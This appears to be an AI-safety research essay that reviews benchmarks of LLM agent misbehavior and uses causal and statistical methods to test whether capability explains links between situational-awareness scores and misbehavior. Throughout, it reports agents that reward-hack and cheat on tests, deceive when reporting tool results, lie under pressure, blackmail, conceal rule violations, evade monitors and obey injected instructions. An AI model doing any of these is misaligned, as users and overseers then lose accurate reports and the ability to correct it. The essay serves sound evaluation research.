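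This benchmark counts only successful cheating. An agent that tries to rig a comparison but makes a mistake gets the same score as one that refuses to cheat. In the formula, s is zero for every model but c still varies, so the rate could rise with capability even if propensity did not.

The trend also depends on whether agents can stop and ask for human help. When Zhong and colleagues gave them this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated about half the time, changed much less. With this option, GPT-5, the most capable model in the study, would no longer be among the worst.

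In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to remove both effects of capability. They gave each agent a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and described the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent learned that the error was not its fault. The agent then received up to 12 messages that increased the pressure, for example by moving up the deadline or threatening to replace it. Any use of the harmful tool counted as misbehavior. The 5,874 tasks covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-proliferation, which includes an AI copying itself or acquiring resources without permission.

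Across 12 models, the average misbehavior rate was 46.9%, ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its Pearson correlation with capability was only about 0.10, with capability measured by each model's LMArena rating, which comes from users voting on pairs of answers. The paper is inconsistent about the sign. Misbehavior rises slightly with capability according to a figure caption, but safety rises slightly according to the main text. Either way, the rating accounts for only about 1% of the variance in misbehavior.

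This may be partly because the relationship between model size and misbehavior runs in opposite directions at different developers. OpenAI's o3 misbehaved less than the smaller o3-mini (10.5% against 33.2%), but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro misbehaved more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (79.0% against 68.0%).

The design does not completely remove capability as a confound. To use the safe tool properly, an agent must first collect information with other tools, while the harmful tool needs no input. A weak agent might therefore turn to the harmful tool because it is easier. The rates also depend on the harmful tool's name. When the name sounded innocent, o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, though the warnings about the tool stayed the same. The correlation of 0.10 is for tools with harmful-sounding names.

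When asked directly, models answered that the harmful tool was against the rules in more than 99% of cases. A precursor test of rule knowledge would have given all the models nearly the same score, so it could not have predicted which ones would break the rules.

### When stronger models find the tasks easier

Reward hacking, a common form of misbehavior in programming tasks, means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how well an agent's program does on tests the agent can see and on hidden tests, and treats the gap as reward hacking. Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller gaps, though even the strongest still had one. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, and the weaker ones fell behind on the hidden ones. Poor programming without any reward hacking would produce the same pattern, so the smaller gaps are weaker evidence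 of better behavior than they seem.

*EvilGenie* (2025) plotted reward hacking against the share of problems each model solved. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones hacked less. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at higher rates when the problem was ambiguous. The study could not rule out that improving models hack as much as before, but on harder tasks.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzles, each with five levels of difficulty and deliberate opportunities to cheat. Harder Wordle games allowed fewer guesses, for instance, and harder Tower of Hanoi puzzles had more disks. Most models cheated more as the puzzles got harder. This suggests that stronger models may cheat less on a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks simply because they need to less often.

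*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on 20 programming tasks, three times each, and concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users reported in earlier ones. But more models tended to attempt cheating on harder tasks, and the two tasks with no attempts were among the easiest, so these 20 tasks can't show how the same models behave on problems well beyond their abilities.

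### Lying

The strongest evidence that misbehavior rises with capability comes from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models state falsehoods under pressure and separately asks them what they believe. Across 27 models from five families, training compute had a Spearman correlation of −0.599 with honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to be less honest. Compute had a correlation of 0.873 with factual accuracy. Wang and colleagues also found a positive correlation between capability and blackmail or leaking.

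Some of this rise may come from models knowing more. A model can't lie about a question if it has no settled belief to contradict, as when it gives a different answer each time it is asked. As models learn more facts, they can lie about more questions, so the correlation could partly reflect a growing ability to lie, as with the successful cheats in *ImpossibleBench*.

Newer models don't show one consistent direction. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks. One version of each pair was neutral, and the other gave the agent a reason or opportunity to deceive, such as a penalty for failure or a check that would be easy to fool. The share of deceptive runs in the second version was as follows for three Claude models:

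| Model | Reporting the results of tools | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 28.0% | 97.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.2% | 68.1% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.0% | 64.4% | 83.3% |

The two newer and more capable models deceived about half as often as Haiku when reporting what a tool had returned, but more than twice as often when coding. The coding result doesn't hold for DeepSeek's V4 models, where the larger Pro version deceived in 21.9% of coding tasks and the smaller Flash version in 43.5%. In the long tasks, five of the nine models had rates of 94% or more, so their rates differ too little to show much of a relationship with capability or a precursor.

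### Comparisons within model families

Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences in training. Li, Fung and colleagues gave agents 40 scenarios, each with a performance target that the agent could reach by breaking a rule. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial could honestly invite only 30 eligible people, but could meet its quota of 50 by altering other patients' records. One version of each scenario required the agent to reach the target, and another only gave it an incentive to do so.

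Misbehavior rates for 12 models ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Compared with their 2025 predecessors, models in four product families had higher rates and models in five had lower rates. Only two changes were clearly larger than sampling error, an increase of 22.8 percentage points for Grok and one of 14.9 points for GPT. Size made no consistent difference either. The larger gpt-oss model misbehaved more than the smaller one (36.2% against 28.8%), but the larger Qwen3.6 model misbehaved less (28.8% against 43.8%).

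Llama-4-Maverick shows how a low rate can be misleading. It had the second-lowest rate, at 16.2%, but the third-highest average severity. Severity is scored from 0 to 5, and only scores of 3 or more count as intentional violations. Many of Llama's runs must therefore have received low scores above zero, which indicate negligence or mistakes the agent corrected. The model may have been too careless to misbehave deliberately.

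*AM-Bench* found that smaller models in the GPT-5.4 family misbehaved more often, with rates of 12.5% for the full model, 14.3% for mini and 18.5% for nano. With 875 responses per model, the difference between the full model and mini could be chance, but the difference between the full model and nano probably isn't. Newer versions misbehaved less. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 4.2%, and Claude Sonnet's rate fell from 7.0% in version 4.5 to 0.2% in version 4.6. Among Google's models, however, the larger one misbehaved more, with rates of 62.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 54.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

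Capability may also change how models misbehave without changing how often. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) tested ten model variants and found misbehavior rates from 22.37% to 98.23%, with eight above 65%. The kind of misbehavior varied with model family and capability. In scenarios where the agent had to serve someone's interests, high-performing models such as Gemini 3 Flash often chose roundabout methods that concealed the violation. A test that counts only open rule-breaking could miss these violations and make the stronger models seem better behaved.

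### Agents in business and at the command line

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied misbehavior that the researchers had not tried to provoke. AI agents ran competing vending-machine businesses in a year-long simulation and could email one another. The researchers classified 2,583 emails from 13 models, counting threats, manipulation, price-fixing proposals and false factual claims as misaligned. About 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, most of them because of false claims, and the rate for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%.

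Twelve of the models had also run a vending business without competitors, and the researchers ranked their capability by the profit they made there. This ranking had a Spearman correlation of −0.07 with the misalignment rate. With judges from two other developers, the correlations were −0.11 and −0.05. More capable agents were also no more likely to send misaligned emails to weaker agents.

However, profit from vending machines is a narrow measure of capability, and some of the rates are imprecise because the number of emails per model ranged from 21 to 469. In a sample of 50 emails, the classifier's first stage also caught only 57% of those that a human had labeled as misaligned. Such errors, if random, weaken correlations, but the three judges ranked the models similarly, so measurement error is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

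*No More, No Less* studied a milder fault, following instructions unrelated to the user's task. The researchers removed necessary information from the instructions for 89 command-line tasks and put it where the agent would find it, such as in a file comment. They placed an irrelevant instruction next to it, such as one to create a marker file. The two models completed similar shares of the original tasks, 73% for GPT-5.5 and 70% for Claude Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.5 ignored only 27% of the irrelevant instructions, while Claude ignored 94%.

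The published figures for all ten models give a Pearson correlation of 0.22 between completing the original tasks and ignoring the irrelevant instructions, and a Spearman correlation of −0.22. Without Claude Opus 4.7, the Pearson correlation becomes −0.46. Including or excluding this one unusual model therefore changes whether more capable agents seem better or worse behaved, and the data support little more than the weak relation that the study reports.

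### Which models the results cover

The studies cover several generations of models, and some of the disagreement between them may come from changes in training.

| Study | Models | Newest models include | Misbehavior as capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The MASK Benchmark* | 27 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Rises |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 12 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Almost no relation |
| Zhong and colleagues | 8 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | Mostly rises, but not among Claude models |
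| Li, Acquisti and colleagues | 12 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro | Almost no relation |
| *No More, No Less* | 10 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | Direction depends on one model |
| Li, Fung and colleagues | 12, plus 9 predecessors | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | Differs between families |
| *AM-Bench* | 10 | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Falls among GPT models, but not among Gemini models |
| Xu and colleagues | 9 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 | Differs between tasks and developers |

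Both clear rises are in models from 2025 or earlier. Developers may since have trained their best models more thoroughly against lying and cheating, which would weaken or reverse the relation. But the tests changed too, so this is only a guess. Running the MASK questions on current models would be a better check than comparing rows of the table.

### What this means for the correlation

The second premise, that misbehavior rises with capability, holds for only some sets of models and tests. The choice of models and test therefore determines whether capability can explain a correlation between precursor scores and misbehavior.

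The product rule introduced with the safetywashing analysis, a × m, gives the correlation between a precursor score and misbehavior that capability would account for. Here a is the precursor score's correlation with capability, and m is misbehavior's correlation with capability. Suppose a were 0.8 among the 12 models in *PropensityBench*. With m at 0.10, capability would account for a correlation of only 0.08. If the precursor score's correlation with misbehavior were 0.5, the remaining 0.42 would have to come from something else.

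This conclusion applies to those 12 models and that measure of capability. A correlation of 0.10 across 12 models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.50 to 0.64, so the relation could be much stronger among models in general. If m were 0.5 in another set of models, capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.4. A better measure of capability than users' votes might also correlate more strongly with misbehavior, even among the same 12 models.

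Capability can also hide a real association. Suppose that, with all variables standardized,

misbehavior = b × precursor + g × capability + noise

Here b is the effect of the precursor at a fixed level of capability, g is the effect of capability at a fixed level of the precursor, and the noise is unrelated to either. The correlations with misbehavior are then:

- for capability, g + ab
- for the precursor, b + ag

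If capability has no correlation with misbehavior, g must equal −ab. Substituting this into the second expression gives b(1 − a²). With a and b both at 0.8, the precursor's correlation with misbehavior is only 0.29, although its effect at a fixed level of capability is large.

Capability and misbehavior could appear unrelated even if situational awareness made models more likely to misbehave. More capable models might have more situational awareness but also better safety training, and the two effects could cancel out. A researcher might then see no need to adjust for capability, and conclude from the weak correlation of 0.29 that situational awareness hardly matters.

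If misbehavior falls as capability rises across a set of models, a positive correlation between precursor scores and misbehavior would be stronger evidence for the precursor, because it would appear despite the effect of capability.

*AM-Bench* comes closest to measuring a precursor and misbehavior in the same models, and its results don't suggest a positive correlation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met all four reasoning criteria in 99.8% of its responses and almost never misbehaved. Gemini 3 Flash met all four in only 30% and misbehaved in 54.6%. But one of the criteria is recognizing that misbehavior would be wrong, which is closer to moral judgment than to situational awareness and probably goes with good behavior. A fairer test would score awareness of the threat and the opportunity separately from that judgment, before the agent had a chance to act.

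## What causal role capability could play

The objection's third premise is that general capability is a common cause of high precursor scores and misbehavior. But capability could be related to them in other ways, and in some of these cases adjusting for it gives the wrong answer. In *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification*, Wysocki, Lawson and Rhemtulla (2022) argue that researchers can't decide what to adjust for from correlations alone, and have to propose a causal structure and defend it. They cite reviews of psychology journals, which found that more than half of the studies gave no reason for their choice of control variables.

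A causal diagram represents such a structure with arrows that run from causes to effects. Two variables can correlate if a path of arrows connects them, even if some of the arrows point backwards. Here the precursor score and misbehavior are connected through capability:

precursor score ← capability → misbehavior

Adjusting for a variable means comparing models that have the same value of that variable. Adjusting for a variable in the middle of a path normally blocks the path. The exception is a collider, a variable that the arrows on both sides point into. A collider already blocks the path, and adjusting for it opens the path. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) uses these rules to sort small diagrams by whether adjustment removes bias, adds it or makes no difference. To estimate an effect, researchers should block the paths that carry a false association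 and leave open the paths that carry the effect.

### A common cause

The objection assumes the causal structure in the diagram above. A larger model might know more about itself because it retained more of its training text, and misbehave more because its harmful plans succeed more often. If its self-knowledge plays no part in the misbehavior, capability is their only connection, and no correlation remains among equally capable models. If self-knowledge does contribute, there is also a direct arrow from it to misbehavior. Adjusting for capability does not remove this direct effect, so the remaining association estimates the precursor's effect.

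If capability affected misbehavior only through skill with tools, researchers could also remove the confounding by comparing models with equal tool skill, without measuring general capability.

### A cause that works through the precursor

capability → precursor → misbehavior

A more capable model might be better at noticing that nobody is watching, and misbehave for that reason. Situational awareness would then be a mediator, a variable through which capability affects misbehavior. If capability has no other route to misbehavior, it doesn't confound the relationship between awareness and misbehavior. The unadjusted correlation reflects the effect of awareness, and adjusting for capability doesn't change the expected estimate of that effect.

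Controlling for capability makes the estimate of awareness's effect less precise. If awareness and capability correlate at 0.9, only 19% of the variance in awareness remains among equally capable models. The standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) becomes about 2.3 times as large, and researchers would need about five times as many models to regain the lost precision. If an extra standard deviation of awareness raises misbehavior by 0.6 standard deviations, the raw correlation is 0.6 but the partial correlation is only about 0.31. A critic might conclude that capability explained half of the association, even though awareness is the whole mechanism.

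Adjustment can do more damage if something unmeasured affects both awareness and misbehavior. Suppose developers differ in how much they train their models on long agent tasks, and each standard deviation of this training raises both awareness and misbehavior by 0.3 standard deviations without changing general capability. If awareness has no effect of its own, its apparent effect before adjustment is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Adjusting for capability leaves only 0.19 of the variance in awareness, including all of the part that comes from agent training, so the apparent effect rises to 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.47. Cinelli and colleagues call this bias amplification.

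### A precursor that is part of capability

Strategic reasoning helps with mathematics, programming and most other benchmarks, so it is partly what a capability score measures. The first arrow may therefore run the other way:

strategic reasoning → capability → misbehavior

If better reasoning makes a model more capable in general, and general capability lets it carry out harmful plans, then capability is a mediator. Adjusting for it blocks the path through which reasoning affects misaligned behavior, a mistake known as overcontrol.

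Correlations can't show whether capability is a mediator or a common cause. Suppose capability correlates at 0.8 with strategic reasoning and at 0.6 with misbehavior, and reasoning correlates with misbehavior at 0.48. Either structure would produce these numbers, since 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and in both, the association between reasoning and misbehavior disappears at equal capability. But improving a model's reasoning would increase its misbehavior if capability is a mediator, and leave it unchanged if capability is a common cause.

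Overcontrol can happen even if reasoning affects misbehavior directly. Suppose the precursor score and the capability score are both imperfect measures of reasoning, each correlating with it at 0.9, and the true effect of reasoning is 0.6. The precursor score alone gives an estimate of 0.54. Adding the capability score lowers that estimate to 0.30, because the effect is now split between two equally good measures of the same ability.

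The choice of benchmarks for the capability score affects what controlling for it removes. Wang and colleagues used two knowledge tests, which they note don't measure planning or tool use. Controlling for such a score leaves in any confounding by agentic skill. A broader score would remove more of that confounding, but it would also remove more of what a strategic reasoning precursor measures.

Some precursor scores include capability by design. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models on 29 tasks. The tasks cover three factors: misaligned motives such as power-seeking, capabilities that enable harm such as hacking, and evasion of monitoring, which includes situational awareness and deception. The product of the three factor scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.84 with how often the models failed in 400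 simulated cases of harmful, covert behavior.

The 0.84 correlation is strong, but one of the three factors is a form of capability, so it can't show how much awareness or motive contributes. Adjusting for general capability would remove part of what the score is meant to include. Huang and colleagues argue that capability alone cannot explain the risk, because GPT-5.2 fails much less often than Gemini 3 Pro despite having similar capabilities. They also found correlations of about 0.8 across scenarios within some single models, such as Kimi K2.5, which differences in general capability between models can't explain.

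### A threshold

Causal diagrams show which variables affect which, but not how. A precursor might matter only above some level of capability. For example, awareness might make no difference to misaligned behavior among weak models, because they can't act on what they notice, but a large difference among strong ones.

| Model | General capability | Awareness score | Misbehavior rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
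| G | weak | 30 | 3 |
| H | weak | 50 | 2 |
| I | weak | 70 | 3 |
| J | strong | 50 | 10 |
| K | strong | 70 | 20 |
| L | strong | 90 | 30 |

The correlation over all six models is 0.77. The usual adjustment assumes that awareness has the same effect at every level of capability, and it gives an increase of 0.25 percentage points in misbehavior for each point of awareness. The correct figure is zero for the weak models and 0.5 for the strong ones, so a developer with a strong model would underestimate the effect by half. Estimating the effect separately at different levels of capability avoids this error but leaves fewer models for each estimate.

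Huang and colleagues' score applies the same idea gradually, by multiplying the motive, evasion and capability scores. Suppose a model's motive score is 0.3 and its evasion score rises from 0.4 to 0.8. That rise adds 0.024 to the product if the capability score is 0.2, and 0.108 if it is 0.9.

A precursor could also stop mattering once every model has enough of it. Situational awareness averaged 0.71 in Huang and colleagues' tests, while two forms of active evasion, deliberate underperformance and sabotage, averaged only 0.18 and 0.21. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was highly aware of monitoring but much less likely to act against it than Gemini 3 Pro.

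Older models may have been below such a threshold. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness "weakly implausible" based on evidence from models up to mid-2025, although that rating depended heavily on how strictly they scored the studies. A correlation across old and new models could therefore mix models that lack the precursor with models that all have plenty of it.

### Selection

Researchers mostly test models that developers have released, and developers may hold a model back because of how it did in safety checks. If the checks look for models that are both highly aware and prone to misbehave, release is a collider:

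awareness → release ← misbehavior

Studying only released models has the same effect as adjusting for release. Suppose developers train 100 models, with 25 in each combination of high or low awareness and high or low misbehavior, so the correlation between the two is zero. If release checks stop the 25 models that are high in both, the correlation among the remaining 75 is −0.5, and awareness appears to protect against misbehavior.

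Selection can also hide a real association. If 40 of the 100 models are high in both, 40 are low in both and the other 20 are high in only one, split equally between the two, the correlation is 0.6. If checks screen out 30 of the models that are high in both, the correlation among the remaining 70 is 0.3.

If developers weigh misbehavior against capability when they decide which models to release, and awareness is only correlated with capability, adjusting for capability removes the false association between awareness and misbehavior. Adjusting doesn't help if awareness itself affects the checks used in that decision.

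Capability can be a collider too. Suppose some developers train on more text, which raises situational awareness, and others do more training on agent tasks, which raises misbehavior. Both kinds of training raise capability. Among models of equal capability, those with more of one kind will tend to have less of the other. If the two kinds of training are uncorrelated and each correlates at 0.7 with everything it affects, awareness and misbehavior are uncorrelated overall, but adjusting for capability creates a partial correlation of about −0.32.

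Tests also select for capable models, because weak models often fail to produce an answer researchers can score. Wang and colleagues ran the InjecAgent benchmark, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. The share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models and had a correlation of 0.55 with capability. Llama-3.1-8B gave only 116 valid outputs out of 300 and resisted the attack in 31.9% of them. Its resistance rate would be 12.3% if every invalid output counted as a successful attack, and 73.7% if every one counted as safe.

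### Other common causes

Capability may be only one of several common causes, and adjusting for it doesn't remove the others. Release date, already raised against the safetywashing analysis, is one of them. Wang and colleagues found the negative correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking in their original 21 models. Among the 19 models they added later, the correlation was 0.07 (0.54 for the first batch of six and 0.01 for the second batch of 13). They don't conclude that newer generations behave differently, but the contrast shows why a study should report the release dates of its models.

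The amount of safety training is another candidate. In the enlarged set, models with similar capability scores behaved very differently depending on their developer. Among the more capable models, the rate of avoiding blackmail and leaking ranged from 1% to 100%. After adjustment for capability, the developer still accounted for about a third of the variation in how models ranked. Differences in safety training would explain this, though Wang and colleagues warn that their capability score may also miss differences in agentic skill.

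Safety training could also raise precursor scores. When developers teach a model its rules, they may also teach it what it is, who made it and how people will use it. Models with more safety training would then be more aware of their situation and better behaved, and awareness would appear to reduce misbehavior even among equally capable models.

Training text about AI could have the opposite effect. A model trained on many descriptions of AI safety tests may recognize one more easily, and if the same texts describe AI systems that blackmail or sabotage, it may also be more likely to imitate them. This is a hypothesis, but Huang and colleagues similarly suggest that models favor AI interests over human ones partly because training data contains more and more text that AI wrote or that favors AI. Two equally capable models could differ in how much of this text they were trained on, so an association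 that remains after adjusting for capability doesn't prove that the precursor causes misbehavior.

How much a model reasons before answering is easier to study, because users can turn this reasoning on and off in some models. Huang and colleagues compared three Qwen models with and without this thinking mode. Thinking raised their misaligned-motive scores by 18% to 33% and also generally improved their harm-enabling capabilities, especially the ability to act autonomously. A study that tested some models with thinking and others without it could find a correlation caused by this setting alone.

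### Failed attempts that count as safe

The measure of misbehavior can also depend on capability. *ImpossibleBench*, for example, counts only successful cheating, so it scores a failed attempt the same as a refusal to cheat. This is outcome contamination, in which capability affects the recorded rate by changing how often attempts succeed, regardless of how it affects the tendency to cheat.

When an evaluation counts only successful attempts at harm, differences in capability can reverse a trend. Suppose a weak model attempts harm in 60% of cases and succeeds in 25% of those attempts, while a strong model attempts harm in 30% of cases and succeeds in 80% of those attempts. The recorded rates are 15% and 24%, so the strong model looks worse even though it attempts harm half as often.

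AgentHarm, another of the benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' study, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable models, had the best safety score of the 18 models they compared, at 0.89, but it had one of the worst scores for resisting malicious instructions. Its safety score doesn't show whether it refused the harmful tasks or failed at them.

Huang and colleagues' simulations have this problem in a stronger form. A case counts as a failure only if the agent completes the harmful objective and a GPT-4.1 monitor misses it. An agent that tries and gets caught counts the same as one that never tries. Since the precursor score includes skill at deception and other ways of evading monitoring, part of the 0.84 correlation may show only that models good at evading monitors in one test are good at it in another.

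Adjusting for general capability would remove only part of this contamination, because a model can be unusually good at deception for its level of capability. Recording attempts separately from successes is a better solution. Sehwag and colleagues count any use of a harmful tool, and Ruan and colleagues examine whether scheming in an agent's reasoning leads to scheming in its actions. Completed harm is still the right outcome to measure for a developer who wants to know how much damage a model would do, and is unsuitable only for studying what models tend to attempt.

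Evaluation awareness can also make the recorded rate of misbehavior too low. A model that recognizes a test might behave well during it and misbehave in real use. Its high precursor score would then be paired with a low recorded rate, and adjusting for capability wouldn't correct the error.

### Three meanings of "uninformative"

Calling a precursor score uninformative could mean that its correlation with misaligned behavior is not evidence of causation, that the score does not improve predictions for someone who already knows the models' capability (it lacks incremental validity), or that it has no predictive value at all.

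The table shows how these differ in three invented cases. Its figures are the shares of the variance in misbehavior that each predictor accounts for. In each case, capability and the precursor score correlate at 0.8, and whichever of them affects misbehavior correlates with it at 0.6. In the last case, researchers have only a capability score that correlates with true capability at 0.8.

| Case | Precursor score alone | Capability alone | Both |
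|---|---|---|---|
| Capability is a common cause | 23% | 36% | 36% |
| Capability works through the precursor | 36% | 23% | 36% |
| Common cause, with an imperfect capability score | 23% | 23% | 28% |

In the first case the precursor has no effect on misbehavior and no incremental validity, but it still predicts 23% of the variance, which could be useful to someone who had no capability score. In the last case the precursor also has no effect on misbehavior, but it adds five percentage points to the variance predicted because it carries information about capability that the capability score missed. So incremental validity doesn't prove causation. Its absence doesn't rule out causation either, since a precursor completely determined by capability would add nothing even if capability affected misbehavior only through that precursor.

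Whether researchers need a causal diagram depends on what they want to establish. According to Wysocki and colleagues, a study meant only to improve prediction can adjust for whatever measures people already use. But critics often use incremental validity to argue that a new measure just measures the same thing as an old one. That amounts to proposing a confounder, so it needs a causal justification. The objection that situational awareness is just capability is an argument of this kind, so anyone who makes it has to explain why capability is a common cause of situational awareness scores and misaligned behavior and not, for example, a mediator between them.

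There is some evidence that measures of propensity help predict behavior even after accounting for capability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that adding propensity to capability improved predictions, and that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks. The evidence for measures of ability is weaker. Wang and colleagues tested whether models that were better at judging records of agents' actions were also more likely to avoid blackmail and leaking, after adjusting for capability. The partial correlation was 0.37 when they measured this skill by the share of safe records a model labeled correctly, and 0.04 when they gave safe and unsafe records equal weight. Neither correlation was statistically significant, but with only 20 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate association.

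### When a confounded precursor stops working

Suppose a developer has a set of models in which capability raises both awareness scores and misbehavior, and awareness itself has no effect on misbehavior. In each model, the misbehavior rate is a quarter of the awareness score. The developer uses this rule to predict the misbehavior rates of four new models.

| New model | Awareness score | Predicted misbehavior | Actual misbehavior |
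|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, with the usual training | 80 | 20% | 20% |
| Equally capable, with better safety training | 80 | 20% | 3% |
| Less capable, trained on examples of misconduct | 40 | 10% | 35% |
| Capable, with facts about itself removed from the training data | 40 | 10% | 20% |

The prediction is right for the first model because capability and misbehavior are related in the same way as before. It fails for the second and third because training changed their misbehavior without a matching change in capability. A capability score would have failed on both too.

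The developer of the fourth model lowered its awareness score directly, hoping to make it safer, but the cause of the misbehavior is still there. Removing awareness would have worked if awareness had been the cause. A capability score would have predicted this model's behavior correctly. A precursor can therefore be good enough for ranking similar models and still be useless as a training target.

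## Removing capability from the correlation

The objection's fourth premise is that precursor scores and misbehavior are only weakly associated among models of equal general capability. Two models rarely have exactly the same capability, so researchers usually test this premise with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely precursor scores and misbehavior would be related if capability did not vary.

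### Calculating a partial correlation

The calculation needs three ordinary correlations: r_pm between precursor score and misbehavior, r_pc between precursor score and capability, and r_cm between capability and misbehavior.

partial correlation = (r_pm − r_pc × r_cm) / √[(1 − r_pc²)(1 − r_cm²)]

The numerator subtracts r_pc × r_cm, the correlation that capability alone would produce, from the correlation between precursor scores and misbehavior. The denominator rescales the result because precursor scores and misbehavior both vary less once the part that capability predicts is removed.

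Suppose the precursor score correlates with capability at 0.8, and both correlate with misbehavior at 0.6. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 between the score and misbehavior, which leaves 0.12. Dividing 0.12 by √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.6²)), which is also 0.48, gives a partial correlation of 0.25.

The same number can also be calculated by correlating two sets of residuals. A model's precursor residual is its actual precursor score minus the score predicted from its capability by a straight-line fit. It measures how far the model is above or below what its capability would suggest. The misbehavior residual is calculated the same way, using misbehavior in place of the precursor score.

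The six invented models from the start have either weak or strong capability, so the fitted line predicts the average of each group. The weak models' precursor scores of 20, 30 and 40 become residuals of −10, 0 and 10, and so do the strong models' scores of 60, 70 and 80. The misbehavior residuals in each group are −1.7, 3.3 and −1.7. The products of the paired residuals sum to zero, so the partial correlation is zero, even though the raw correlation was 0.90. Reordering the misbehavior rates to rise with the precursor scores within each group gives a partial correlation of 0.87.

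Capability leaves some of the variance in misbehavior unexplained, and the squared partial correlation is the share of that remainder that the precursor explains. In the example with a partial correlation of 0.25, capability explains 36% of the variance, and the precursor explains 6.25% of the other 64%. That adds four percentage points, so the two measures together explain 40% of the variance.

A partial correlation from a small panel of models is very imprecise. An approximate 95% interval comes from converting the correlation to z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], adding and subtracting 1.96 / √(n − 4), where n is the number of models, and converting both ends back. For a partial correlation of 0.25 across 18 models, the interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.65, so the association at equal capability could be strong, absent or slightly negative.

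The raw correlation of 0.6 is statistically significant, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.83, but the partial correlation of 0.25 is not. The interval around the partial correlation includes both zero and 0.6, so the result does not establish that capability explains the association. An interval around 0.25 would exclude zero only with about 63 or more models, assuming the models are independent.

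### Noise in the capability score

The formula removes only what the capability score measures. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, which was still significant. Across 10,000 repeats of the simulation, controlling for the ratings left a false association 92% of the time.

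The ratings had a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of their variance reflected what they were meant to measure and the rest was error. Error in a capability score weakens its correlations with both precursor scores and misaligned behavior, so the formula subtracts too little.

Suppose true capability correlates at 0.8 with precursor scores and at 0.6 with misbehavior, and nothing else connects precursor scores to misbehavior. Their raw correlation is then 0.48, and the partial correlation controlling for true capability is zero. If the capability score has a reliability of 0.8, each of its correlations shrinks by a factor of √0.8, to 0.72 and 0.54. The product of these is only 0.38, so controlling for the capability score leaves a partial correlation of 0.16.

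| Reliability of the capability score | Partial correlation when the true value is zero |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.48 |

In this example, a noisier capability score always leaves more of the false association. Westfall and Yarkoni had instead reported that false positives were most common at moderate reliability and rarer when reliability was very low. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this happens because the earlier analysis gave the predictor and the control the same reliability. As both become very noisy, all of the predictor's correlations shrink toward zero, including the false one. If the precursor test were always as noisy as the capability score, the false partial correlation would rise to about 0.21 and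 then fall as the noise increased. Zoh and colleagues proved that when only the control is noisy, the bias shrinks steadily as the control improves.

Testing more models doesn't remove this bias. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a researcher would wrongly find a significant association at a threshold meant to limit such errors to 5%. With 30 cases, correlations of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.8, the rate was 7%. With 30,000 cases it was 25%, even though the correlations were only 0.2. A larger sample reduces random error, which makes any association that the noisy control fails to remove more likely to be significant. The false partial correlation of 0.16 would be significant about 9% of the time with 18 models, but about half the time with 150.

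Researchers who know the reliability of their capability score can correct for measurement error by dividing each of the score's correlations by the square root of its reliability before using the formula. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include the measurement error in the analysis. Researchers can also use these models to calculate how reliable the control would have to be for a finding to hold. The partial correlation of 0.25 in the first example would fall to exactly zero after correction if the capability score had a reliability of 0.8.

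### What a knowledge test leaves out

Capability benchmarks have many questions, so the particular choice of questions adds little noise. Wang and colleagues combined two tests into a capability score and estimated their reliability at 0.96 for MMLU and 0.97 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These reliabilities mean only that a different set of similar questions would rank the models in almost the same order. A knowledge test can be very consistent and still be a poor measure of general capability. If it correlates with general capability at 0.9, it controls for general capability only as well as a measure with a reliability of 0.81 would.

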